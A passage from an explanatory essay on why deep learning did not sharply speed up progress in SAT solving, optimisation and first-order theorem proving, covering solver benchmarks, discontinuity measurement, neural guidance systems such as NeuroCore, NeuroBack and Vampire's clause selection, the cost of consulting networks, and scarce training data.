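# Why deep learning did not sharply speed up progress in SAT solving, optimisation and other search-heavy fields

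## The fields, their record, and what would count as a break

In a search-heavy field, programs find answers by trying very many candidates under exact rules. Such programs play chess, look for errors in chip designs, draw up airline crew rosters and prove theorems in formal logic. Deep learning instead takes a neural network, a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and tunes those numbers on examples until the outputs are right. From about 2012, neural networks replaced the older methods in image recognition, speech recognition and translation. In the search-heavy fields, the older methods stayed and kept improving at roughly the same pace as before.

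People have offered several explanations for the difference, all of which assume it is real. Checking that means looking at the programs, how people score them, and about thirty years of results.

### SAT, and one conflict worked through

The plainest problem of this kind is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. Take a logical formula over variables that can each be true or false. Is there any way of setting the variables that makes the whole formula true? Solvers read the formula as a list of clauses. A clause is a few alternatives with "or" between them, and every clause has to hold. Here is a formula with three clauses:

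- not *a*, or *b*
- not *a*, or *c*
- not *b*, or not *c*

A formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ possible settings. With three variables there are eight, which a person could check by hand, but formulas from industry can have millions of variables, so checking every setting is impractical.

Modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. The solver guesses a variable's value, propagates the consequences, and records a new constraint after each dead end. Suppose it guesses that *a* is true. The first clause can then hold only if *b* is true, so the solver sets *b* to true. The second clause forces *c* to be true in the same way. The third clause now fails, because it requires *b* or *c* to be false.

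The solver then traces the clash back to its cause. *b* and *c* clashed, but both were true only because of *a*, so the guess about *a* was enough to cause the failure. The solver adds a new clause, "not *a*", and takes back the guess. With *a* false, the first two clauses hold for any values of *b* and *c*. Setting *b* to false satisfies the third.

The new clause saves almost no work in a formula this small. In a large formula, the solver might have made a thousand unrelated guesses before it got to *a*, and without the new clause it could reach the same dead end again under every other combination of those guesses. Learned clauses in real formulas usually contain several variables, and each clause rules out a whole region of the search.

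The setting "*a* false, *b* false" is also a certificate, meaning a simple program can check it, so nobody has to trust the solver. If a formula has no solution, the certificate is a proof that lists the learned clauses in order, each following from what came before, and ends in a contradiction. The annual SAT Competition made such proofs mandatory in 2013.

### Two neighbouring problems and three ways of keeping score

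Mixed-integer programming means finding the best value of a linear quantity, such as total cost, under linear constraints, when some variables must be whole numbers, like the number of lorries to send out. The usual solver starts by ignoring the whole-number rule, which makes the problem easy and gives a limit on how good any answer could be. If the result is 2.4 lorries, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one with at most 2 lorries and one with at least 3. It drops any branch whose limit is worse than a solution it already has.

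First-order theorem proving uses a richer logic than SAT, with statements about "every" object and "some" object. Given axioms and a conjecture, the prover assumes that the conjecture is false and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. There may be infinitely many consequences, so the hard part is choosing which to work on next.

The most common score in all three fields is the solve count, the number of benchmark problems a program solves within a fixed time limit. PAR-2, which also accounts for speed, is the average running time with each unsolved problem counted as twice the limit, so lower is better. Under a 5,000-second limit, a solver that finishes one problem in 100 seconds and fails on another scores 5,050. Game programs play each other instead, and their results determine their Elo ratings. A given lead in Elo points means the same expected score at every level of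 play; for a 200-point lead, it is about 76%.

### Sizing a break

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures sudden progress in years. In its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the size of a jump is the new gain divided by the average yearly gain before it, minus the years that actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

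The group reports jumps of ten years or more and calls those of a hundred years or more "large". It also judges whether the earlier trend was clean enough for the new point to be surprising, and calls a jump "robust" only if it was. This matters a lot with short or noisy series, where almost any new point will miss the trend line.

A break is either a jump or a lasting change of slope, sized in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives two examples of a change of slope. The land speed record has no jump of more than ten years when measured against a single straight line through its whole history, but around the arrival of jet-propelled cars it went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising by 164. Book production in Western Europe went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43, shortly after the printing press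 appeared. AI Impacts generally waits for two fast points in a row before starting a new trend, because a single fast point may be luck.

The group found jumps of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 trends it examined. But it had sought out trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share among technologies in general is probably lower.

Even the most famous event in deep learning is small on this scale. ImageNet was an annual contest in labelling photographs. In its first year, 2010, the best entry had an error rate of 28.2%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got 16.4% of the images wrong, while every other entrant got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of earlier progress in raw error, four on a logarithmic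 scale, and six using the reciprocal of the error. None of these reaches ten years, let alone a hundred. But the estimates rest on only two earlier contests, the minimum needed to calculate a rate, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve entirely ambiguous. 2012 was a turning point because the rest of the field then changed its method. The same test should apply to SAT, namely whether a neural method took over or progress sped up.

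### Thirty years of SAT solvers on one set of machines

Comparing SAT solvers across decades is difficult because each generation ran on different computers and formulas. For *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) collected past winners of the SAT Competition and got them running again. Many links to the code were dead, and some of the original authors had to search their old computers for it. The team tested the solvers on identical machines from 2016, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem, using six sets of competition problems dating from 2002 to 2022. A later talk, *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024), added the 2023 problems and a much bigger anniversary collection. By then, the team's patches to the old programs totalled nearly 10,000 lines.

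| Solver | Solved of 400 (2022 set) | Solved of 5,355 (anniversary set) | Main novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP, 1997 | 7 | 795 | Clause learning |
| Chaff, 2001 | 47 | 1,715 | Fast propagation, quick rule for guessing |
| SatELite-GTI, 2005 | 148 | 2,598 | Simplifying the formula before the search |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 190 | 3,027 | Simplifier and search in one program |
| Glucose, 2012 | 201 | 3,199 | Better choice of which learned clauses to keep |
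| MapleCOMSPS, 2016 | 237 | 3,570 | Separate modes for solvable and unsolvable formulas |
| Kissat, 2020 | 276 | 3,886 | Local search alongside CDCL |
| Kissat-MAB, 2021 | 284 | 3,953 | Steadier rule for guessing |

PAR-2 also improves, falling from about 5,800 seconds for MiniSat to about 3,600 for the 2021 winner, as calculated from the team's running times on the 2022 set. The lowest scores in the table need some care, because the 2022 organisers wanted problems that would challenge that year's solvers. GRASP solves under 2% of that set but 15% of the anniversary collection, so the rise from 7 to 284 problems solved makes early progress look steeper than a fairer mix of problems would.

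Biere and colleagues describe the yearly gains as mostly rather slow, with jumps every three to five years. They put one jump around 2006, when solvers began to use preprocessing, which simplifies the formula before the search starts, chiefly by eliminating variables. They see another somewhere between 2016 and 2020, depending on the benchmark, and credit it to a combination of local search, rephasing and more aggressive variable elimination. Local search starts from a complete setting of the variables and flips them one at a time to repair unsatisfied clauses. Rephasing occasionally resets the values the solver tries first. Biere and colleagues leave separating the techniques' contributions to later work.

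By the AI Impacts method, the 2005 jump was worth about four years of progress at the earlier rate. The best earlier solver on the 2022 problems was BerkMin, from 2003, which solved 77. GRASP, from 1997, solved 7, so the number solved had risen by just under 12 a year. SatELite-GTI then solved 148 in 2005, a gain worth about six years at that rate, only two years after BerkMin. Preprocessing doesn't account for all of that gain, because the 2005 version of MiniSat solved 135 without the simplifier.

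Between MiniSat in 2008 and the 2019 winner, the number of problems solved rose from 190 to 245, or 5 a year. Against that trend, Kissat's 276 in 2020 is a jump of about five years. The jump is just over ten years, enough to pass the threshold, if the earlier trend includes only the slower period from 2016 to 2019. But CaDiCaL, Kissat's predecessor, had already solved 266 with the same main ideas in 2019 without winning that year's contest, so some of the apparent jump in 2020 comes from looking only at winners.

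Yearly gains did not increase after 2012 either. On the 2022 set, the best winner solved about 13 more problems each year from 1997 to 2012, and about 9 more each year from 2012 to 2021. On the anniversary set, the yearly gain fell from about 160 to about 84. This is decent evidence against a speed-up but only weak evidence of a slowdown, because solve counts can understate gains as the easier problems run out.

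The museum's account of what made each winner better does not mention neural networks. The closest thing to machine learning is in Kissat-MAB, where MAB stands for "multi-armed bandit", a simple statistical rule for choosing between options based on their results so far. The solver uses it to switch between two ways of guessing, without training it beforehand on a large collection of examples.

### Whether that counts as progress

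Some researchers are unimpressed by the record. The museum's founders created it partly to rebut the claim that SAT solving had seen "no major performance breakthrough" for close to two decades. They attribute the claim to João Marques-Silva, who made the case in a 2019 talk, and Karem Sakallah, who made it in a 2023 seminar. Both know the field well, having written GRASP, the solver that introduced clause learning.

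The people on the other side aren't neutral either, as they admit. Biere wrote or co-wrote several of the winning programs, including Lingeling and Kissat, and Froleyks and Heule have often sat on the committee that runs the competition and picks its problems. A reviewer pointed out that all four have a stake in showing that newer solvers are better. Developers also tune each solver on problems from previous years, so recent solvers may have an advantage on recent problems. The team replies that no solver in the 2023 study was developed with access to the 2022 problems, and that the solvers rank in the same order on the 2011 set, which few people would still be tuning for.

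That answer seems enough to show that solvers have improved on competition problems. Results outside the competition are more mixed. Biere and colleagues themselves cite a study by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, which tested the winners of 2016 to 2020 inside programs that call a SAT solver repeatedly on slightly changed formulas. The newer solvers were mostly no better than MiniSat on a family of optimisation tasks. Bruno Dutertre did find gains over MiniSat on formulas from software and hardware verification, but the solvers ranked very differently than in the competition.

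The two camps disagree partly about what counts as a "breakthrough". Going from 190 solved problems to 284 in thirteen years is real progress, but it is less than half the pace of the previous eleven years, when faster propagation, preprocessing and better rules for guessing raised the count from 7 to 190. The disagreement makes little difference to the question about deep learning, because neither camp describes a break after 2012 that came from a neural network.

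A large lead in one year's competition is weak evidence of a break, as the 2023 results show. That year's winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, solved 285 of the new problems, against 232 for the 2022 winner. A lead of 53 in one year would be the largest step in a long time. But on the 2022 problems SBVA-CaDiCaL solves 272, fewer than the 2021 winner does. On the 2023 problems, the 2019 version of CaDiCaL also beats the 2022 winner, with 256. The new ingredient in SBVA-CaDiCaL was a better implementation of a 2012 idea, adding variables to shorten a formula. The competition asks entrants to submit benchmarks, and Biere and colleagues suspect that several teams submitted ones that suited techniques of this sort.

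### Smooth progress elsewhere, up to 2013

Before deep learning arrived, progress in SAT resembled progress in other fields. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected the performance data she could find on SAT, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Improvements tended to be incremental, and on a scale of years they formed fairly smooth curves.

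Grace's SAT figures come from the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, with 190,074 timings on 3,015 problems. Performance rose by 5–15% a year depending on the type of problem, though some individual problems became far easier while others hardly changed. Go programs gained about one stone, the unit of handicap in Go, a year over three decades. Chess programs improved steadily, by around 50 Elo points a year. The record for the largest factored number grew by about 5.5 digits a year. Some mixed-integer programming algorithms roughly doubled in speed each year, but that rate may well not hold in general. Grace warns that people had drawn attention to this field because of its fast progress, and other optimisation problems gave less consistent results. In most of these fields, faster hardware accounted for a good part of the gains.

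Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the unit of measurement, so a smooth curve in one unit does not rule out a break in another. Each time a chess program's speed doubles, the number of positions it examines doubles too, while its Elo rating rises by a fixed amount. Grace notes more generally that progress slowing on one measure is always accelerating on some other measure.

Her study ends at almost exactly the right time to serve as a baseline, though she had already noted faster progress in some vision tasks. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, which reprints her summary, adds that progress in machine learning had generally sped up by 2017.

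### First-order provers up to 2026

First-order theorem proving has its own championship, CASC, which held its thirty-first edition in July 2026. Sutcliffe (2026) sets out the rules in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*. Systems compete to solve the most problems with an acceptable proof. The problems come from a public library called TPTP, with a preference for new ones that the entrants have not seen. The organiser shuffles the formulas so that no system benefits from the way they were written, and leaves out problems that nearly every system solves and problems that none solves.

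That last rule makes for a good contest, but the eligible problems get harder as provers improve, so solve counts from different years do not show a trend. To compensate, the competition reruns winners from earlier years, along with a version of the prover Prover9 unchanged since 2009. CASC's *Entrants' System Descriptions* (2026) calls this version "the CASC fixed point, against which progress can be judged". According to CASC's *The CADE-28 ATP System Competition*, Prover9 solved 138 of the 500 problems in the 2021 first-order division, while E, a long-standing rival from Germany, solved 368 and the winner, Vampire, solved 448.

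Vampire dominates this field more than any solver dominates SAT. It has won at least one division every year since 1999, according to Vampire's *Trophies*, and Sutcliffe (2016), in *Things you Can't do With a Vampire*, counted wins in the main first-order division at all of the previous 14 contests. In 2025 it became the first system to win all eight divisions. TU Wien's *Huge success for VAMPIRE* reports that it solved more problems than all its competitors combined.

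From one version to the next, however, the changes can be small. In the division for higher-order logic, where statements can also range over functions and sets, the new Vampire solved 463 of 500 problems in the TPTP results for 2024, and the previous year's version solved 447. In the results for 2025, the new version solved 449 and the old one 455. Scores this close to the maximum of 500 leave little room for large gains.

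Up to 2025, the victories came from conventional methods. A prover like Vampire runs a schedule of many search strategies, some for only a fraction of a second, and the skill lies in choosing strategies that solve problems the others miss. CIIRC CTU's *The Vampire theorem prover dominates all eight categories at the world championship* (2025) credits the eight wins to a set of strategies prepared by Martin Suda of the Czech Technical University, and to better handling of arithmetic and equations. Suda aimed to add neural guidance the following year.

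A theorem prover like Vampire keeps a growing pile of derived clauses and must repeatedly choose which one to work on next. In *Efficient Neural Clause Selection Reinforcement*, Suda (2025) calls this arguably the most important choice point. He trained a network to make the choice in Vampire and reported a 20% performance boost. This is an example of learned guidance, in which a network guides the search but the exact rules of logic still determine what counts as a proof.

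Vampire used the networks in the competition in 2026. The developers had trained several on the TPTP library and tested them on held-out problems from it, where they did worse than on the training problems but still better than Vampire without them. In one competition log from TPTP (2026), three of the first seven strategies that Vampire launched used a network. These three were for long searches, and each was allowed roughly a thousand times as much computation as the four conventional strategies, which were there to find proofs quickly.

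*World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (TU Wien Informatics, 2026) reports that Vampire again won every division by a wide margin. In one sense, this was when deep learning reached first-order proving. But Vampire had also won every division the year before without any neural networks, so the wins don't show how much the networks added. A 20% gain is worth having, but it is not obviously more than ordinary engineering can achieve. Jeff Machado, an independent researcher, entered a revived Prover9 in the same contest with its 2009 inference methods unchanged. He had added a multi-core schedule, a filter for irrelevant axioms and a small decision tree that picks strategies. In his own tests, it did about a third better than the frozen version.

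## The view that cheap exact feedback favours search over learning

A SAT solver gets constant feedback on its guesses, because a bad combination soon leads to a conflict. An image classifier has no comparable rule for detecting, partway through labelling a photograph, that it is on the wrong track. *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (Selsam and Bjørner, 2019) puts the solver's speed at tens of thousands of assignments and roughly ten thousand conflicts a second. If a solver can find mistakes this quickly, avoiding them saves little time. A neural network might make better guesses, but running it takes time that the solver could have spent searching.

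Researchers who build learned guidance accept much of this. Suda points out that a perfect clause-selection rule for a theorem prover would pick only the clauses that end up in the proof. That would leave nothing to search for, so computing the rule must be intractable, and developers have to trade the quality of each choice against the computation it requires. For SAT, Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers* that networks consulted during the search tend to lose to simple rules that run orders of magnitude faster, even if the networks might make better decisions on average.

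### The break-even rule

A search of *N* steps at *t* seconds each takes *Nt* seconds. If guidance cuts the number of steps by a factor of *r* but makes each step *c* times slower, the search takes (*N*/*r*) × *ct* seconds. It is then *r*/*c* times as fast, so guidance saves time only when *r* is larger than *c*.

A solver that makes 10,000 decisions a second spends 0.1 milliseconds on each. Waiting 10 milliseconds for a network at each decision raises that to 10.1 milliseconds, so *c* is 101. The network then saves time only if it shrinks the search by a factor of more than 101. Selsam and Bjørner estimate that one query on an industrial-sized problem may take hundreds or thousands of milliseconds, even with a graphics processor in the same machine. At 500 milliseconds a query, *c* would be about 5,000.

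The obvious remedy is to query the network less often. If the solver queries it once, before the search, and the query takes *q* seconds, then a search that used to take *T* seconds takes *q* + *T*/*r*. This is faster whenever *q* is less than *T*(1 − 1/*r*). If the query takes two seconds and the advice removes a tenth of the search, guidance saves time on any formula that would otherwise take more than 20 seconds. On the hard problems in the SAT Competition, where the limit is 5,000 seconds, two seconds hardly matter and *c* is close to 1.

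But a network that runs only once, at the start, gives coarser advice because its only input is the original formula. The advice can't reflect the guesses the solver makes later or the clauses it learns.

The usual rule for guessing has neither problem. Many solvers keep an activity score for each variable, which counts the conflicts the variable took part in and gives recent ones more weight. The solver then guesses a value for the unassigned variable with the highest score. In MiniSat, each new conflict multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.95, so a conflict from a hundred conflicts ago has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. At ten thousand conflicts a second, the scores mostly reflect the last hundredth of a second. The solver therefore already learns something from exact feedback about the formula it is working on, using very little computation, and a network would have to improve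 on that to be useful.

### NeuroCore, and the same solver with random numbers

Selsam and Bjørner built NeuroCore from a simplified version of NeuroSAT, a network that had learned to solve toy formulas without a separate solver. NeuroCore only guides a separate solver. When a formula has no solution, a subset of its clauses is often enough to produce the contradiction, and such a subset is called an unsatisfiable core. NeuroCore predicts which variables appear in the core, in the hope that these are good variables for the solver to guess early.

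It represents the formula as a graph. Each clause is a node, each variable has one node for "true" and one for "false", and lines connect each clause to the variable nodes it contains. The network gives every node a list of numbers and updates each list four times using the numbers of neighbouring nodes. It then turns these numbers into one score per variable. Nearly all later systems for SAT also use a graph neural network of this general kind.

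The modified MiniSat queries the network once every 100 seconds and replaces all its activity scores with the network's predictions. The new scores fade within a fraction of a second, but by then the search may have moved to a different part of the formula.

On the 400 problems of the 2018 SAT Competition, the modified MiniSat solved 205, about 10% more than the original's 187. Glucose went from 186 to 206, and Microsoft's Z3 from 161 to 170. On 303 hard scheduling problems, the modified Glucose solved 20% more than the original within an hour. The training data included easier subproblems of those scheduling problems.

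Selsam and Bjørner then replaced the network's scores in Glucose with random numbers. On the competition problems, the random version solved exactly as many as the version with the network. The benefit there seems to have come from occasionally perturbing the search, which doesn't require a neural network. On the scheduling problems, random scores solved 2.5% fewer problems than plain Glucose, so there the network had learned something useful. An earlier version of the paper had reported that random scores badly hurt the solver, but a bug had caused the code to randomise them at every decision.

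The 10% figure for NeuroCore is therefore poor evidence that learning helps. The 20% figure is better evidence, but only for a single private collection of problems that resembled the training data. The guided solvers also used 20 graphics processors, shared among 400 runs, which the plain solvers did not need.

### NeuroBack asks once

*NeuroBack* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reduces computation by running its network only once, before the search, on an ordinary CPU. This took 0.3 to 16.5 seconds, with an average of 1.7. It was built on Kissat, a much stronger solver than MiniSat or Glucose.

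NeuroBack predicts which value the solver should try first for each variable. Its training examples came from backbones. A variable belongs to the backbone if it has the same value in every solution of the formula, so a wrong guess about it is bound to force the solver to backtrack. The team trained the network to predict the values of backbone variables and then used it to suggest values for all variables. Here is how many problems Kissat solved with three ways of choosing the first values:

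| First value for each variable | 2022 set (308 problems) | 2023 set (353 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Always true (Kissat's default) | 193 | 198 |
| Random | 197 | 190 |
| The network's prediction | 203 | 204 |

The paper's headline gains of up to 5.2% and 7.4% use different baselines. The 5.2% gain is over Kissat's default on the 2022 competition set. The 7.4% gain is over random values on the 2023 set, where random values did worse than the default. The 2023 gain over the default was 3.0%. Each set had 400 problems, but the table leaves out those that the network couldn't process within the memory limit. Guided Kissat behaves like ordinary Kissat on those problems, so the percentage gain over the full sets is probably smaller.

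Ten extra problems on the 2022 set is about what competition winners gained per year from 2012 to 2021, which would be a respectable result for one component. But switching from "always true" to random values changed the number solved by +4 in one year and −8 in the other, so gains of ten and six are not much larger than what an arbitrary change can produce.

With a query this short, *c* is very nearly 1 on any problem that takes Kissat more than a few minutes. The gain is still only 3–5%, and the time spent running the network is too short to explain why it isn't larger.

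### SAT guidance in 2025 and 2026

NeuroCore's advice fades almost at once because the solver overwrites the scores. Tönshoff and Grohe (2025), in *Learning from Algorithm Feedback*, avoid this with a network that runs once and gives every variable a weight and a preferred value. At each decision, the solver multiplies its own up-to-date score by the weight, so the advice lasts for the whole search and adds only one multiplication. To train the network, they tried several sets of weights on each formula and rewarded the ones that led to fewer decisions. On some families of problems, the guided solvers ran more than twice as fast.

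Eriksson and colleagues instead predicted the order in which the solver should guess the variables. This sometimes cut the solver's work by more than half on random formulas with up to 200 variables, but it made no significant difference on the problems of the 2024 SAT Competition.

They also measured how much a good first guess helps. They picked 50 variables at random from a formula and forced each of them to come first in a thousand runs. In a random formula with 150 variables, the best first choice was 63% faster than the median. With 200 variables the advantage was 13%, and with 250 it was under 6%. In four industrial formulas, it ranged from 0.8% to 22.5%. These results suggest that advice given at the start matters less as the search gets longer, though a whole recommended order could help more than one good first guess.

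Restoring the recommended order during a run doesn't seem to help the solver. Eriksson and colleagues tried this in MiniSat every thousand conflicts or so. They used the order that the network was supposed to learn, based on the conflicts in an earlier run on the same formula, rather than a network's prediction. On larger problems, MiniSat was fastest when the order was never restored, possibly because each restoration overwrote the more recent activity scores.

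The newest system, from October 2026, is the clearest test of the break-even rule. For *SAT-ACT*, Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) replayed runs of the solver CaDiCaL up to a chosen decision, tried several guesses there, and let the solver continue from each. They trained a network to rank the guesses by how the runs turned out. When the solver calls the network, it also passes in the current state of the search, including learned clauses.

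On small generated formulas, up to five guidance calls per run reduced the number of conflicts by 21–44%, depending on the family. But CaDiCaL often solves these formulas in a few milliseconds, and the calls took 69 to 101 milliseconds in total, so the guided runs took longer overall.

The competition problems are hard enough that guidance can save more time than it takes. The guided CaDiCaL made at most three calls per run, each taking eight to ten seconds on an ordinary processor. It solved 0, 2 and 3 more problems than plain CaDiCaL on the 2023, 2024 and 2025 sets, which have 400 problems each. Overall, it solved 21 problems that plain CaDiCaL missed and missed 16 that plain CaDiCaL solved, a difference that could easily be luck. The time savings look more reliable. On the 752 problems that both versions solved, guidance reduced the total time by 10.15%, and the guided version was faster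 on about 60% of them. Both versions ran with some settings changed from CaDiCaL's defaults, so the gain over the standard solver may be different.

Plain CaDiCaL averaged about 800 seconds on those 752 problems, and the guided version about 720, a saving of about 10%. Waiting for the network took at most 29 seconds per problem, based on three calls at the average of 9.7 seconds each. If the network had taken no time, the saving would have been at most about 14%.

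If the network took no time to run, the solver could call it more often, which might help. On the small formulas, which had 40 to 200 variables, going from three calls to five increased the reduction in conflicts from 11% to 21% in one family and from 33% to 44% in another. But when Sun and colleagues applied the same networks to formulas with 200 to 400 variables, the reduction with three calls fell to under 4% in both families, though it was still 28% in the third.

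None of this work seems to have won a medal in the SAT Competition. According to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, Kissat won all three gold medals in the 2024 main track, well ahead of runners-up descended from older Kissat versions. SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025) reports that MallobSat, which spreads the search over many processor cores, won the 2025 parallel track. SAtRes (2026) reports that satsuma-iter+kissat won the 2026 main track with 276 problems solved, and that a version of Mallob won both parallel tracks. These announcements don't mention a neural network.

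Some SAT solvers use simpler kinds of learning, as we would expect from the break-even rule. Kissat-MAB switches between ways of guessing using a statistical rule that takes almost no computing time. Selsam and Bjørner describe how the developers of another solver, CryptoMiniSat, trained a small decision tree to recognise useless learned clauses and compiled it into the program.

### First-order provers, where guidance does better

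Learned guidance has gone further in first-order theorem proving, where Vampire won the 2026 championship with neural networks in some of its strategies. Part of the reason is probably that a bad choice does more harm there than a bad guess in SAT, which the solver can undo. When a prover selects a clause, it combines that clause with all the clauses it selected before and adds the results to the clauses waiting to be selected.

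Suda also designed the network to keep *c* low. The part that needs the most computation, a graph neural network, runs only once, at the start, and produces a list of numbers for each symbol and each input clause. When Vampire derives a new clause, much smaller networks combine the numbers of its parents and its symbols, reusing earlier results where possible. A clause's score never changes, so Vampire can keep the waiting clauses in a sorted queue. The whole model has about 250,000 parameters and takes up about one megabyte.

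In *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026) tested this design on problems from Isabelle, Coq and Mizar, three systems for writing formal proofs. Each problem had a time limit of roughly 12 seconds, which included the time spent running the network. On problems held back from training, Vampire's default strategy with guidance solved 25% more of the Isabelle problems, 93% more of the Coq problems and 101% more of the Mizar problems than it did without guidance, so *r* clearly exceeded *c*.

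They also removed the ordering restrictions that normally stop Vampire from deriving too many clauses. Without them, the share of TPTP problems it solved fell from 55% to 40%. With a trained network it rose to 61%, so the learned choices more than made up for the loss of a standard piece of theory. (The usual restrictions and a network together reached 70%.)

The gains depend heavily on the problems being familiar to the network, though. A network trained on one collection did worse than no network on the others, except that one trained on TPTP helped on the Mizar problems. But TPTP contains many problems from Mizar, and the benefit disappeared once the team removed them. Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the networks mostly learn to handle each collection's way of stating problems, rather than how to prove theorems in general. Training a single network on all four collections took 17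 days and mostly removed this weakness.

Guidance also adds less to a prover that already runs many different strategies. After 20 days of searching for good strategies, a schedule combining guided and unguided strategies solved 4.1% more TPTP problems than a schedule of only unguided ones. At about ten seconds per problem, the advantage was 12.2%, which users of proof assistants would notice because they usually call a prover for a few seconds at a time. Both gains are much smaller than the doubling on the Mizar problems, where guidance was compared with one fixed strategy.

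### Certificates

Exact checking also limits what a network is allowed to do. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* requires certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers in the main track, and the programs that check the proofs are formally verified, according to SAT Competition's *Output Format*. A network that answered "no solution, 99% certain" without a proof would get no credit. AlexNet could win ImageNet despite its errors, but engineers can't verify a chip design with a solver that is sometimes wrong.

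A solver guided by a network can still produce certificates. A learned clause follows from the formula no matter which guesses led to it, so bad guidance slows the search but can't produce a wrong answer. The need for certificates explains why researchers use networks to guide ordinary solvers, but not why the guidance helps so little.

In principle, certificates also limit *r*. If a formula has a solution, perfect advice would give the right value for every variable, and the search would end almost immediately. If it has none, the solver must still produce a proof, which advice can't make shorter than the shortest one its method allows. The results so far don't suggest that this limit is the main obstacle. Of the 18 extra problems MiniSat solved with NeuroCore, 16 were satisfiable. With SAT-ACT, CaDiCaL solved nine more unsatisfiable problems and four fewer satisfiable ones.

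### Why cheaper networks have not won

The break-even rule is correct as arithmetic, and it explains why nobody runs a large network at every decision of a SAT solver. But faster processors and smaller networks can reduce *c*. The chess program Stockfish already runs a small network inside a very fast search. Years ago, SAT developers brought *c* close to 1 by running the network only rarely. If the network's running time were the whole explanation, guided solvers should then have clearly outperformed unguided ones. Instead, guidance helped Kissat solve 3–5% more problems and CaDiCaL at most about 1% more.

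The rule also suggests that networks should do best on the hardest problems. In the random formulas that Eriksson and colleagues tested, the network's running time grew in proportion to formula size, while solving time grew exponentially. Above roughly 150 variables, the network's running time was negligible. But its benefit shrank rapidly above 200 variables, so its advice lost its value soon after the running time stopped mattering.

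A defender of this explanation can reply that the advice is poor because it is rare, and that a network fast enough to consult thousands of times a second would do much better. This may be right, since Vampire's network scores clauses throughout the search and its gains are larger than those of any SAT system on competition problems. But in that case, the advantage search gets from quick, exact feedback lasts only until networks get fast enough.

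This view also leaves open why the networks' advice isn't better to begin with. NeuroCore helped on scheduling problems like those in its training data, but did no better than random numbers on the competition's mix of problems. Vampire's networks mostly hurt performance on unfamiliar problem collections. Speed doesn't explain either result, because the same networks took about as long to run on the problems where they helped.

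## The view that there was too little natural training data

Networks that guide SAT solvers and theorem provers do best on problems like the ones they trained on, so perhaps the search-heavy fields had too few problems to train them on.

People take billions of photographs a year, and next year's pictures of dogs will look much like last year's. Recorded speech is also plentiful and consistent from year to year. Entrants in the ImageNet competition had about 1.2 million labelled photographs to train on, and ordinary people could supply the labels.

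Public collections of SAT formulas are small by the standards of deep learning. The SAT competition's main and application sets from 2012 to 2019 listed in *Collaborative Management of Benchmark Instances and their Attributes* (2020) contain 300 to 600 formulas each. The anniversary collection, which covers two decades, has 5,355. A formula from an attack on a cipher may also have little in common with one from a factory schedule except the file format. According to *HardCore Generation* (Cotnareanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), this mixture is a good test for ordinary solvers but unsuitable for machine learning. Companies have many more formulas but often keep them private, because a formula that describes a chip can reveal part of the design.

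Labels also take a lot of computation to produce. Eriksson and colleagues' methods for finding good guessing orders involved solving the same formula many times. That was practical for small random formulas, but the competition formulas would have required far too much computation.

Mixed-integer programming has a similar shortage. *Towards Foundation Models for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2024) points out that earlier studies often used only a few classes of problem. It started from eight common classes and used the language model GPT-4o to write code that generates many new ones.

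### Free formulas and what they lack

A computer can produce millions of random formulas, but they don't resemble industrial ones. The variables in an industrial formula tend to form communities, with many clauses within each community and few between them, much as a circuit consists of parts with a few wires between them. A formula with randomly chosen variables has no such communities.

Several teams have trained networks to imitate industrial formulas. The imitations often resemble real formulas statistically but are trivial to solve. Cotnareanu and colleagues trace this to small contradictions that arise by accident. Suppose a formula contains "*a* or *b*", "not *a* or *b*" and "*a* or not *b*". Together these force both variables to be true. If the generator also adds "not *a* or not *b*", the four clauses contradict each other, and a solver can ignore the rest of the formula.

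Their generator, HardCore, uses a network to find such easy contradictions and then breaks each one by adding an extra alternative to one of its clauses. It took about four seconds per formula, and the results were somewhat harder than the originals. Two earlier generators produced formulas that took almost no time to solve, while a third preserved the difficulty but needed nearly two hours per formula. Adding HardCore's formulas to the training data reduced the error in predicting solvers' running times by 20–50%. Predicting a running time is much easier than shortening it, but the result shows that data was in short supply and that imitations can partly make up for the shortage. HardCore only works for formulas with no solution.

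### A theorem about generated examples

When real examples are scarce, researchers can generate formulas whose answers are known in advance. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proved that, if NP ≠ coNP, any polynomial-time generator of labelled examples for an NP-hard problem samples from an easier subproblem.

The theorem uses some standard terms. A program runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below some fixed power of the input's length. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a certificate. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time.

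The assumption is that NP ≠ coNP. For SAT, this means that no proof format gives every unsatisfiable formula a proof of polynomial length. Most complexity theorists believe it, but nobody has proved it. It is stronger than the better-known P ≠ NP.

Under the assumption, if a generator runs in polynomial time and produces correctly labelled examples of an NP-hard problem, then the task of labelling its examples is not NP-hard. The generator also never produces some examples of the problem.

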